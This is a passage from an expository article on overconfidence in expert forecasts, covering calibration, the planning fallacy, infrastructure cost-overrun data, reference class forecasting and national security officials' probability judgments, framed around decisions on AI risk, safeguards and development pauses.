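# Overconfidence in expert forecasts of AI catastrophe, safety measures and delay

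## What overconfidence in a forecast is, and which forecasts AI decisions rest on

Overconfidence means being surer of a judgment than its accuracy warrants, or rating one's own performance or prospects too highly. Psychologists have measured it in laboratories for decades. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) lists wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles among the events researchers have tried to explain with it. Overconfidence matters for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because governments and companies have to act on forecasts about AI, often years before anyone can check them.

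Such forecasts appear in routine documents. METR (2025), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, published a template for the safety frameworks in which developers set out how they will manage the dangers of their models. The template has headings for estimated timelines to higher tiers of risk, the decision whether to accept a risk, and the effectiveness of safeguards, and a developer can hardly complete any of these sections without making a forecast.

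People who plan large projects tend to expect theirs to take less time and money than similar projects took. This is called the planning fallacy. If people who make forecasts about AI err in a comparable way, decision-makers could in principle correct for it, but they would need to know whether the forecasters err, in which direction, and on which questions.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Moore and Healy found that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different mistakes. Overestimation is thinking that one's performance, ability, control or chance of success is greater than it is, as when a student believes he answered five questions correctly on a ten-question quiz but answered only three. Overplacement is mistakenly believing that one does better than other people, as when a student thinks her score is the best in the class but half the class beat it. Overprecision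 is excessive certainty, which shows up as ranges that are too narrow or probabilities that are too extreme. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, but twenty of them scored above five, their judgments are overprecise.

Overestimation and overprecision can occur independently. Someone who has just taken a quiz might assign a probability to each score she could have got. She overestimates if the average of that distribution is above her true score. She is overprecise if the distribution is narrower than her knowledge justifies.

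Suppose an engineer forecasts how long her team will need to build a filter that blocks dangerous requests to an AI system, and the work takes ten months. If she forecast six months but said anything from three to fifteen months was plausible, she overestimated her team's speed but was not overprecise. If she forecast fourteen months, give or take two weeks, she underestimated her team's speed and was badly overprecise. If she thinks rival teams work faster than hers, she shows no overplacement in either case.

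Moore and Healy found the same separation in an experiment with 82 students, who took eighteen quizzes of ten questions each and guessed their scores before seeing the answers. On the hard quizzes, the students overestimated themselves, averaging 0.71 correct answers but believing they had 1.50. On the easy ones, they slightly underestimated themselves, averaging 8.86 but believing they had 8.64. The pattern reverses when people compare themselves with others, as they tend to think they did worse than others on hard tasks and better on easy ones.

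Moore and Healy attribute this to imperfect information rather than vanity. People are unsure how well they did, so they move their estimates towards what they expected beforehand. They know even less about how others did, so they move those estimates further. Someone who expected a score of five but got one might guess that she got two and everyone else got three, overestimating her score but underestimating her rank. Evidence that a group of experts is overconfident in one kind of judgment therefore doesn't show that they are overconfident in others.

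In AI, overestimation and overplacement matter most when people forecast their own work, such as when a company predicts when its safeguards will be ready or claims that its security is better than its competitors'. Forecasts of when a capability will arrive somewhere in the world, or of how likely a catastrophe is, have less to do with the forecaster's own performance, so the main concern there is overprecision. Moore and Healy judged it the most persistent of the three forms.

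### Calibration, and why one miss proves little

Checking for overprecision requires a set of forecasts with known outcomes. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a judge as calibrated if, over the long run, the share of statements that turn out true equals the probability the judge gave them. For example, 80% of the statements that a calibrated judge rates as 80% likely are true. A judge is overconfident if only 70% of those statements are true, and underconfident if 95% are.

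Suppose an analyst gives a 90% probability to each of ten forecasts about AI, such as that a certain company will release a new model by June or that a certain regulator will publish a rule by December. If she is calibrated, 90% means she should expect about nine to come true and one to fail.

The number of failures also depends on luck. If the ten events are independent and 90% is exactly right for each, the chance that all ten come true is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. There is a 39% chance of exactly one failure, a 19% chance of two and a 7% chance of three or more. Two failures in ten are therefore ordinary for a careful forecaster, but chance would almost never produce thirty failures in a hundred such forecasts.

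Lichtenstein and colleagues also note that one false statement rated at 70% does not discredit the rating, but if a judge rates 10,000 independent statements at 70% and only 25 are true, something is wrong with the ratings. A single miss may raise suspicion of overconfidence, because overconfident people miss more often, but it does not prove overconfidence unless the forecaster claimed certainty. It also cannot establish bias, which is an average error in one direction across many forecasts.

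That reasoning requires independent forecasts and a fair sample, and both are hard to get for AI. Ten forecasts that all depend on whether computing power keeps getting cheaper will tend to succeed or fail together, and ten failures with one cause provide much less information than ten separate failures. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that an experimenter who uses only a few questions may happen to pick ones that most people get wrong, which makes even sensible people look overconfident. A list of famous failed predictions about technology has the same flaw because it leaves out the predictions that came true.

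Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to check for overconfidence. Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at 0.1%, 5% and 30%, and none happens. That outcome fits the 0.1% forecast best, but it would have been more likely than not even if 30% had been right. Nobody can observe a hundred such decades, so any judgment of these experts' calibration has to rest on other questions they answered, and on an argument that skill on those questions carries over to this one.

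Calibration is also only part of accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. The forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it is not. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, reflects both calibration and resolution. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) over all forecasts, so a lower score is better. Two forecasters can get the same score with different weaknesses, so a poor score by itself does not show overconfidence.

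### Bias and scatter

A group of forecasters can also be wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, illustrates both with teams at a shooting range. One team is biased: its shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Another team's shots land all over the target, with the bull's-eye roughly in the middle. Kahneman and colleagues call this noise, but this reference calls it scatter. A team can have both bias and scatter.

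Suppose that an AI system first manages some task in 2030. Five experts who had predicted 2034, 2035, 2035, 2036 and 2036 were biased towards late dates. Five who had predicted 2024, 2027, 2030, 2033 and 2036 show no bias on average, though four of them missed by at least three years. Someone who knows about the first group's bias can move its next forecast earlier. Averaging the second group's forecasts makes them more accurate, but shifting them all earlier or later does not.

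Kahneman and colleagues add that the scatter of shots on a target is visible from the back, where nobody can see the bull's-eye. Likewise, when experts give very different dates for the same future event, we already know that most of them must be wrong by a wide margin. But we can't tell whether the group as a whole leans early or late until the outcome is known.

Bias is also separate from overprecision. An expert whose best guess is always two years too late is biased, but is not overprecise if the stated ranges are wide enough to contain the true date as often as the expert says they will.

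### Honest error and strategic misrepresentation

Overconfident forecasters believe their forecasts, but Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, argues that many forecasters on large projects do not. They practise strategic misrepresentation, which means deliberately distorting a forecast to win approval, money or some other advantage. Flyvbjerg reports a consultant's story of asking an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

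That engineer was not overconfident in any of Moore and Healy's senses. He may have had an excellent idea of the true cost. A planner with optimism bias, by contrast, believes the low figure. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) treats this bias as self-deception and notes that both causes lead to an inaccurate forecast followed by a cost overrun. A record of overruns alone therefore cannot show which of the two caused them.

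Flyvbjerg's rule of thumb is that the main cause of a forecast's error depends on the pressure on the forecaster. Sincere optimism should explain most of the error when stakes are low. Deliberate distortion should explain more when a minister or chief executive is determined to have the project, although optimism still contributes. Flyvbjerg came to this view after a published dispute with Kahneman, who had stressed psychology. By Flyvbjerg's account, they came to agree that both causes operate.

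Sincere overconfidence and deliberate misstatement need different remedies. Feedback and better data may help a sincere forecaster, but they do little for someone who already knows the right answer and has a reason to withhold it. In that case, the remedy has to change either the incentive or who makes the forecast. Incentives in AI can push forecasts in different directions. A company gains from promising powerful systems soon when it is raising money, and from a low estimate of the danger when it is seeking permission to release one. Such incentives are a reason for suspicion, but they are not enough to show that anyone misstated a forecast.

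### Five quantities and the direction of error

Decisions about advanced AI depend on at least five quantities, two of which concern safety measures and delay measures. A safety measure is a safeguard, research programme, security control or rule meant to lower the risk from AI. A delay measure is a pause, slowdown or limit meant to postpone a more dangerous stage of AI development.

In the table, a decision-maker is "too relaxed" if a wrong forecast leads to less protection than an accurate one would justify, and "too cautious" if it leads to more. Both mistakes have downsides. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* reports the term "evidence dilemma" for this situation, in which acting slowly may expose citizens to harm and acting without technical understanding may produce bad regulation.

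| Quantity | Error that makes a decision-maker too relaxed | Error that makes a decision-maker too cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival date of a dangerous capability | Date too late: preparations start after the need for them | Date too early: society pays for precautions before they do any good |
| Probability and severity of a catastrophe | Too low: the risk looks acceptable when it is not | Too high: people give up useful systems to avoid a smaller danger than they feared |
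| Difficulty and duration of containing a catastrophe | Too easy or too short: the decision-maker counts on repairing the damage afterwards | Too hard or too long: the decision-maker forbids systems whose failures responders could handle |
| Cost and duration of safety measures | Cost too high: the decision-maker turns down a safeguard worth having. Duration too short: the decision-maker relies on a safeguard that will not be ready | Cost too low: the decision-maker adopts safeguards that cost more than they are worth. Duration too long: the decision-maker holds a system back longer than necessary |
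| Cost and duration of delay | Too high or too long: the decision-maker rejects a pause worth having | Too low or too short: the decision-maker accepts a pause that costs more than it is worth |

Underestimating has different practical implications across these rows. Suppose an adviser underestimates everything. She expects dangerous capabilities early, which favors caution, but she also thinks catastrophe is unlikely and easy to contain, which favors less of it. She recommends many safeguards because she thinks they are cheap, but sees no hurry to start because she thinks they are quick to build. She is readier to support a pause because she expects it to be short and do little harm. A government that knew she habitually guessed low would still have to examine each forecast separately to decide whether to be more careful or less.

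Some forecasting errors matter only relative to each other. Suppose a government expects a dangerous capability in four years and a safeguard against it in three, which leaves a year to spare. If both take 50% longer than forecast, the capability arrives after six years and the safeguard after four and a half, so the margin grows to a year and a half. If only the safeguard takes 50% longer, it arrives six months too late.

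The rows for safety measures and delay don't show that the same error can have different effects before and after a decision. A company that underestimates the cost of a safeguard may adopt it for that reason and then have too small a budget to finish the work. A longer pause is a greater burden on those who have to wait, but it also gives safety research more time. A government that expects a pause to last two years may plan two years of research, and have only a quarter of it done if the pause collapses after six months.

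Overprecision can do harm even when the best guess is right. Suppose the government in the earlier example, which expects to have a year to spare, has an unbiased forecast of that margin, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the typical error (the standard deviation) is six months, the safeguard has about a 2% chance of coming too late. If the typical error is really two years, the chance is about 31%. The best guess is still one year, but the risk may now be too high for a plan that would have been prudent at 2%.

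## Why projects run late and over budget

People who plan their own work often underestimate the time and money it will take. Psychologists have found this in experiments with students, and other researchers have found it in the budgets of dams, railways and software. They disagree, sometimes bitterly, about the cause, and the cause affects how widely the finding applies. Natural optimism could mislead anyone who plans anything, whereas competition for public money could distort forecasts only where that competition exists.

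Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. As Flyvbjerg recounts, they argued that people plan by thinking through the parts of a task and neglect how similar tasks turned out. They later called this the inside view. A student takes the inside view if she expects to finish her thesis in four weeks because she has four chapters to write and can write one a week. She would take the outside view if she asked how long last year's students needed.

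An inside view tends to give low estimates because a project can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list. The student may allow for a bout of flu, but not for a lost file and her supervisor's holiday as well. Last year's students' finishing times include the delays from their own mishaps, whether or not anyone could have predicted them.

### Students who predicted their own deadlines

Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested this in a 1994 study of 37 psychology students who were writing their final-year theses. On average, the students predicted they would need 33.9 days. They needed 55.5, or 64% longer, and only about 30% finished in the time they had predicted. The researchers had also asked how long the thesis would take if everything went as well, or as badly, as it possibly could. The answers averaged 27.4 days for the best case and 48.6 for the worst. The average thesis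 took almost a week longer than the average worst case, while the students' ordinary predictions averaged only six and a half days more than their best case.

In another study, students estimated the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% likely to finish an academic project. If they had been calibrated, about half would have finished by the first date and nearly all by the last. Only 13% finished by the 50% date, 19% by the 75% date and 45% by the 99% date. Their dates were too early on average and also overprecise, since more than half of the students missed a date they had been 99% sure of meeting.

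Forgetting past delays does not seem to fully explain why people underestimate how long a task will take. In a survey of Canadian taxpayers published in 1997, people correctly remembered when they had mailed their tax forms in earlier years but expected to be quicker this time. They mailed them about a week later than they had predicted. Buehler and colleagues suggest that people blame past delays on outside events, which makes those delays look irrelevant to the next task. Other people's opinions may also matter, since in one experiment the optimism disappeared when people made their predictions anonymously.

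The planning fallacy applies to people's forecasts of their own tasks. When they forecast how long somebody else will take, they tend to allow too much time. If the result holds for AI, a company that forecasts when its own safeguard will be ready is likely to name a date that is too early, while a regulator or rival may well name one that is too late.

Most of these experiments used students and simple tasks. Flyvbjerg largely accepts their results but calls it an open question how far they apply to planning real projects. Large organisations might be expected to do better, because they have more at stake than a student with a thesis, employ professional estimators and keep records of earlier projects.

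### The record of large projects

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compares forecasts with outcomes for 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. For costs, it compares the budget on which officials based the decision to build with the final construction cost, after removing inflation. For benefits, it compares the forecast with the result in the first year of use, such as the number of passengers on a new railway.

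| Project type | Projects with cost data | Average cost overrun | Average benefits as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 96% | 89% |
| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 41% | 42% |
| Rail | 264 | 40% | 66% |
| Tunnels | 48 | 36% | 81% |
| Power plants | 100 | 36% | 94% |
| Buildings | 24 | 36% | 99% |
| Bridges | 49 | 32% | 96% |
| Roads | 869 | 24% | 96% |

All eight types went over budget on average, and none delivered more than its planners had forecast. The averages for bus rapid transit and buildings rest on few projects, so the ranking in the middle of the table means little. The figure for dams is uncertain because Flyvbjerg and Bester give 96% in their table and 85% in their text. Only the 96% is consistent with their overall average of 39%.

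Cost overruns and benefit shortfalls can compound each other. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports on twelve urban rail projects for which it had data on both costs and traffic. On average, costs were 40.3% above forecast and traffic was 47.8% below. A line with those average results would cost 2.7 times as much per passenger as forecast.

Flyvbjerg and Bester found that in about 80% of projects, extra benefits did not make up for the extra cost. Denmark's Great Belt bridge was an exception, costing 45% more than forecast but producing benefits 90% higher than forecast. Some economists have seen such projects as an advantage of underestimating costs. Albert Hirschman argued that planners also underestimate benefits, so not knowing the difficulties leads them to start worthwhile projects they would otherwise have avoided.

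Forecasters do not appear to have improved with practice. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes an earlier set of 258 transport projects in which nine out of ten went over budget, and the overruns stayed about the same size for 70 years.

### How a few disasters raise the average

An average overrun of 40% can be the result of a few very large overruns, with the typical project much closer to its budget. Imagine ten projects, each with a budget of $100 million. Two finish on budget, and the others overrun by 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 100% and 400%. The median overrun, halfway between the fifth and sixth largest, is 15%, but the mean is 60%. One project accounts for $400 million of the $600 million in overruns, and without it the mean would be about 22%.

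Large dams have a similar record. *Big is Fragile* (2016) found a mean cost overrun of 96% but a median of only 27%. Costs more than doubled for two dams in ten and more than tripled for one in ten.

The difference between the typical project and the average is even greater in information technology (IT). Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found a mean cost overrun of 27% in 1,471 projects. One project in six overran its budget by 200% on average. These projects contribute 33 percentage points to the mean, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average. Adding 27% to every IT budget would give most projects money they did not need and leave the worst ones far short.

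Public-sector IT shows the same pattern. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found that the typical project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned. If costs had followed a thin-tailed curve, nearly 99% of projects would have finished between 30% under budget and 25% over, but 18% finished more than 25% over. Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, in a book quoted in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, report that 18% of IT projects overran by more than 50%, with an average overrun of 447% among those projects.

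These planners thought disasters were much rarer than they are, which is a form of overprecision, though they were not especially optimistic about ordinary projects. Flyvbjerg believes common planning tools make this error worse. Project managers often use computer simulations to estimate risk, but the experts who supply the inputs tend to assume thin-tailed distributions, so the simulations give extreme overruns almost no probability.

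*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found that overruns in 5,392 IT projects follow a power law. In its simplest form, a power law makes the share of projects with an overrun above x proportional to 1/x^α, where a smaller α (alpha) means a fatter tail. Doubling x cuts that share to an eighth if α is 3, but only to a half if α is 1. When α is 1, the increase in size offsets the fall in frequency, so larger and larger overruns keep adding to the mean, which has no upper limit.

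*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* compares 23 types of project and finds that only IT has an α of 1 or less, which implies an infinite average overrun. The infinite average is a property of the fitted curve, since no project can cost an infinite amount. In practice, the average overrun in a sample of IT projects may never stabilize, because adding one more extreme overrun can raise it sharply. This makes it a poor guide to the next project's overrun.

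Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the parts of an IT system depend on one another. If one component fails, engineers may have to change the components that rely on it, and then the components that rely on those. A computer simulation of this process produced power-law overruns, but this shows only that such chain reactions could explain the pattern.

### Optimism, deception and selection

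Managers usually explain each overrun differently. The head of a large infrastructure company told Flyvbjerg and Bester that a high-speed rail line had gone over budget because construction was slow, the tunnellers met unexpected ground, and prices rose faster than expected. Flyvbjerg and Bester replied that all three are common on such projects, so his planners should have allowed for them. They thought the root cause was optimism, unless someone had deliberately misstated the figures.

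Flyvbjerg once gave deception much more weight. In 2002, he, Holm and Buhl concluded from the 258 transport projects that the underestimates were "best explained by strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying". One of their reasons was that the overruns had persisted for so long, when experts making honest mistakes should have learned from them. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo objected in 2003 that people often fail to learn from mistakes, especially other people's. The Canadian taxpayers support this objection, since they didn't learn even from their own mistakes.

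Better evidence of deception comes from people who admit to it. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) describes interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs. One planner told Wachs that he had repeatedly raised passenger forecasts and lowered cost forecasts for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the finished project disappointed, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. Executives have also pleaded guilty to fraud for misleading investors about the cost and completion date of two nuclear reactors in South Carolina.

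Such cases show that some planners lie, but not how much of the average overrun is due to lying. Surveys of forecasters cannot settle this either. When asked why their forecasts were wrong, forecasters mention strategic misrepresentation but not optimism. Psychologists would expect that answer even if optimism were the main cause, because people are rarely aware of their own optimism.

Selecting by estimated cost can produce overruns even if everyone is honest and nobody is optimistic. A city wants a bridge that will cost $100 million whoever builds it. Three firms estimate the cost independently, and each is equally likely to arrive at $80 million, $100 million or $120 million. Each firm is unbiased, because its estimates would average $100 million, but the city chooses the lowest of the three.

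There are 27 equally likely combinations of estimates. The lowest estimate is $80 million in 19 of them, $100 million in seven and $120 million in one, so the winning estimate averages $86.7 million. The city will usually go over budget, even though no firm tends to guess low. More competition makes this worse, because with ten firms the winning estimate would be $80 million about 98% of the time.

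Governments make a similar choice when they decide which projects to build, since a project looks better if someone has underestimated its cost. Flyvbjerg and Bester accept that this could bias their data even if the original estimates were "honest and balanced". They cannot measure the effect, because unbuilt projects have no final cost. But selection cannot be the only reason people underestimate, because the psychology students had to write their theses whatever they predicted, and they still predicted too little time.

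Honest planners can also finish late more often than early, because a job can overrun by much more than it can finish ahead of schedule. Suppose a job has a 40% chance of taking ten weeks, a 30% chance of taking 15 and a 30% chance of taking 30. A planner asked for the most likely duration will correctly say ten weeks, but she will be late 60% of the time. The average duration is 17.5 weeks. Some apparent optimism may come from asking planners for the most likely outcome and then treating their answer as an average.

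*From Origami to Software Development* (2012), a review of research on time predictions by Torleif Halkjelsvik and Magne Jørgensen, found that people tend to overestimate how long short tasks will take and underestimate long ones. Optimism alone would not produce that pattern, but uncertainty could. Moore and Healy's students moved their guesses towards the quiz scores they had expected, and someone who is unsure how long a task will take may likewise move her guess towards the length of a familiar task. Her guess would then be too high for a short task and too low for a long one.

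### The dispute over how to measure overruns

Some critics doubt that the overruns are as large as Flyvbjerg reports. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attacked the methods and conclusions of the 2002 study and called the choice between error and lying a false dichotomy. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied at length, and the exchange was heated on both sides.

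One disagreement is about which budget to measure overruns against. Flyvbjerg uses the budget at the decision to build. His critics Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget at the signing of the contract, which usually comes later and gives a smaller overrun. Suppose a government approves a railway at $100 million, signs a contract for $130 million and ends up paying $140 million. The overrun is 40% by Flyvbjerg's method and 8% by his critics' method. The 40% figure shows how well informed the government was when it approved the railway, but the 8% figure is a fairer test of the contractor.

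The two sides also disagree about changes in scope. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui regard these changes, along with the complexity of projects, as main causes of overruns. If a city adds two stations to a tram line after approving it, the city will pay more but also get more, so it seems harsh to call the whole difference a forecasting error. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that planners know such changes are common and still fail to allow for them. That is a good reason to budget for likely changes, but it does not show that the planners misjudged the cost of the line they originally designed.

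The critics are right that the 258 projects are not a representative sample, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues said so themselves in 2002. They included every project for which they could get reliable data, and they argue that this understates the problem, because managers of bad projects have reason to hide their figures. But the sample could also overstate the problem, because some of the data came from auditors, who may take more interest in troubled projects.

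Other datasets give different results. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cite a report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which used a consultancy's records of 542 transport projects. Only 34% went over budget, with an average overrun of 24%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that the institute had removed 56 projects with very large overruns and had assumed that projects were on budget if it found no public evidence otherwise. Among 51 projects for which the institute had collected the data itself, 65% went over budget and the average overrun was 52%. Love's earlier study of 58 Australian projects found overruns in 95%, even though it measured them from the contract stage.

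Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that 86% of the transport projects they studied went over budget, and that costs were on average 28% higher than estimated. The average overrun is above zero in their data and in both Grattan datasets, which supports the claim that planners underestimate costs. The share of projects that go over budget is much less certain. Outsiders cannot easily check Flyvbjerg's figures, because many of his sources supplied data on condition of confidentiality.

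Flyvbjerg and colleagues also argue that honest errors would be random, with about as many overestimates as underestimates. But selection, uncertainty about large tasks, and the fact that delays have more room to grow than savings can make honest forecasts err mostly in one direction. The imbalance rules out the simplest kind of random error, but it does not prove that psychological bias or lying is responsible. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) repeated that the planning fallacy is a poor explanation of overruns and that the evidence for it rests on "methodological artifacts".

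### Correcting estimates with reference class forecasting

A planner can correct an estimate without knowing which of these explanations is right. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that forecasters use the record of similar cases, and Flyvbjerg developed the idea into a method called reference class forecasting. The planner chooses a reference class of similar finished projects, calculates the percentage by which each exceeded its original estimate, and ranks these overruns from lowest to highest.

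Next, the client decides what risk of going over budget to accept. The forecaster uses that risk to find the uplift, the percentage to add to the planner's estimate. For an accepted risk of 20%, the uplift is the smallest percentage that would have kept at least 80% of the past projects within budget.

The ten imaginary projects can serve as a small reference class for a new project estimated at $200 million. A 10% uplift would have covered five of the ten, so a client who accepts a 50% risk of overrunning should budget $220 million. A 30% uplift would have covered eight, so reducing the risk to 20% takes a budget of $260 million. Reducing it to 10% takes a 100% uplift, or $400 million. The client would still be exposed to an overrun like the tenth project's, which would bring the cost to $1 billion.

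The right level of overrun risk depends on the client. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that an organisation with many projects can use the mean overrun, since projects that finish under budget help pay for those that go over. A client with one very large project cannot spread the risk and often chooses a 20% risk of overrun. The most cautious client they had worked with chose 5%.

Uplifts can be very large in practice. For a planned nuclear waste store in Switzerland, forecasters calculated that the cost estimate needed an uplift of 67% to reduce the risk of overrun to 50%, and 202% to reduce it to 20%. The corresponding uplifts for the schedule were 40% and 104%, so if the planners expected the work to take ten years, they would need to allow more than twenty to reduce the risk of delay to 20%.

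*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) sets out an older, five-step version of the method that keeps more of the planner's own judgment. The planner chooses a reference class, documents its outcomes and makes an intuitive estimate for the new project. She then considers how well such estimates have predicted past results, and the worse they have done, the further she moves hers towards the class average. The corrected estimate is the class average plus p times the difference between the intuitive estimate and that average, where p runs from 0 (the estimates predict nothing) to 1 (they predict perfectly). If similar railways cost $7 billion on average, the planner expects $4 billion and p is 0.5, the corrected estimate is $5.5 billion.

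The first practical test of reference class forecasting is hard to interpret. In October 2004, consultants reviewed the business case for an Edinburgh tram line with a basic estimate of £256 million. Its planners had added £64 million, or 25%, for unforeseen costs. Based on the reference class, limiting the risk of overrun to 50% required an uplift of 40%, for a budget of £357 million, and limiting it to 20% required an uplift of 57%, for a budget of £400 million. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui count the tram as a failure of the method because it cost more than the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that a budget with a 20% risk should be exceeded one time in five, and that the planners had in any case gone back to conventional estimates. Both replies are fair, but they also mean that the tram is not evidence for the method.

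More useful evidence comes from studies that compare forecasting methods on many projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that about a dozen independent evaluations support reference class forecasting. They quote one by Batselier and Vanhoucke, who used data from real construction projects and found that reference class forecasting predicted both cost and time better than the other methods they compared. Another evaluation is less direct, because it concerns the training of forecasters in geopolitical tournaments, where nobody estimates the cost of a project. The case for the method is fairly good for construction, where records are plentiful, and much weaker elsewhere.

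Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that estimators would do better to collect more detailed information about the project itself. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that simple models often predict better than elaborate ones, and that extra detail encourages the inside view. Experimental evidence partly supports Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui. People tend to allow less time for a whole task than for its parts added together, so an estimator who breaks a project down may at least produce a higher figure. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend using both approaches.

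Deliberate distortion is harder to correct than honest optimism. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) argues that reference class forecasting can still help, because it relies on past outcomes instead of the planner's word, but expects it to meet more obstacles. For example, the people who would have to adopt the method may benefit from low forecasts. A planner who knows that the finance ministry will add 30% to every estimate could also submit a lower one, so that 30% would no longer be enough.

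Every version of the method depends on the choice of reference class. As *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) describes, a class limited to projects that closely resemble the new one may contain too few to learn much from, while a very broad class provides plenty of data about projects that may have little in common with it. Planners tend to make this harder by insisting that their project is unique. Flyvbjerg gives the example of California's high-speed railway, which is the first in California but has dozens of predecessors elsewhere.

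Nobody had landed people on the moon before the Apollo programme, so NASA had no past landings from which to calculate how much to add to its cost estimate. Its cost engineers first estimated $10 billion. The agency's leaders told them that they were wrong to assume everything would work, and the engineers raised the figure to $13 billion. The leaders then increased it to $20 billion on their own judgment. By Flyvbjerg's account the programme finished on budget, but we cannot infer from one success how often such a guess would be right.

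## How officials and engineers have judged wars, accidents and disasters

Wars and major accidents are rare and differ from one another, so there are too few similar cases for reference class forecasting. Researchers have had to look for overconfidence indirectly, by asking officials many smaller questions with checkable answers, scoring old intelligence reports, and comparing engineers' risk calculations with what later happened.

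### Judgments about world affairs

The largest such dataset comes from Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyses 63,130 judgments by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Nearly three-quarters of the officials were military officers and the rest were civilians. They answered his surveys between 2015 and 2023 while studying at four military education programmes in North America and Europe.

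Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

The officials were much too sure of their answers. Statements they rated at 90% were true only 57% of the time, and statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. Even when they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

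The officials did know something, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But their excess certainty outweighed that benefit. An official who says 90% and is right 57% of the time gets an average Brier score of about 0.35 on those statements, which is worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% to everything. The officials averaged 0.28 overall, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% every time. Friedman calculates that 96% would have improved their scores by being less certain of every judgment.

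The officials' training and careers don't seem to have protected them from overconfidence. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys online did about as badly. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did much better, though on different questions. Events they rated as 95% likely happened about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials.

Friedman also tested a remedy. Before starting the survey, 689 officials spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certain answers. These officials averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who did not read this, and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. That is a worthwhile improvement for two minutes of reading, but 0.274 is still worse than the score for answering 50% to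 every question. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

The surveys measured quick intuitions, and officials presumably think harder about real decisions. Friedman argues that intuitions matter anyway, because first impressions influence later analysis and officials often must decide quickly. The choice of questions could also have exaggerated the result, since a survey full of surprising facts would make anyone look overconfident. But he used more than 250 questions and found the same pattern in all nineteen groups of officials and in almost any subset of the questions.

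Intelligence analysts have been underconfident in their ordinary work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that fifteen Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put 94% of the events on the correct side of 50%, but they expressed more doubt than their record justified. They were most underconfident about the harder questions and those that mattered most to policymakers.

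Mandel and Barnes think accountability explains this. The analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager, often after consulting colleagues, and they knew that a confident mistake on an important question would have serious consequences. Another possible explanation is that the questions were easy. One published example is a forecast that two countries were very unlikely to decide on an offensive war within six months, and an analyst can get many such forecasts right by expecting nothing dramatic to happen. Mandel and Barnes doubt that easy questions are the main reason, because they should not make people more underconfident about the hard ones.

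The two studies support opposite corrections. Friedman advises officials to treat a judgment of 90% as something closer to 60%. Mandel and Barnes found that changing each 90% to 100% and each 75% to 90% in the Canadian forecasts reduced the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Either correction would have made the other study's judgments less accurate.

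Mandel and Barnes therefore warn other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts. Few agencies could do so at present, because most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. Smaller studies have had mixed results. Friedman cites one of 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation, which were overconfident at first but improved over time, and another of 99 American forecasts, which were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

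### Hopes of victory and exaggerated threats

The officials Friedman studied were more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones, which he calls a bias towards false positives. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true 33 percentage points less often than that, while statements they rated 10% likely were true 22 points more often.

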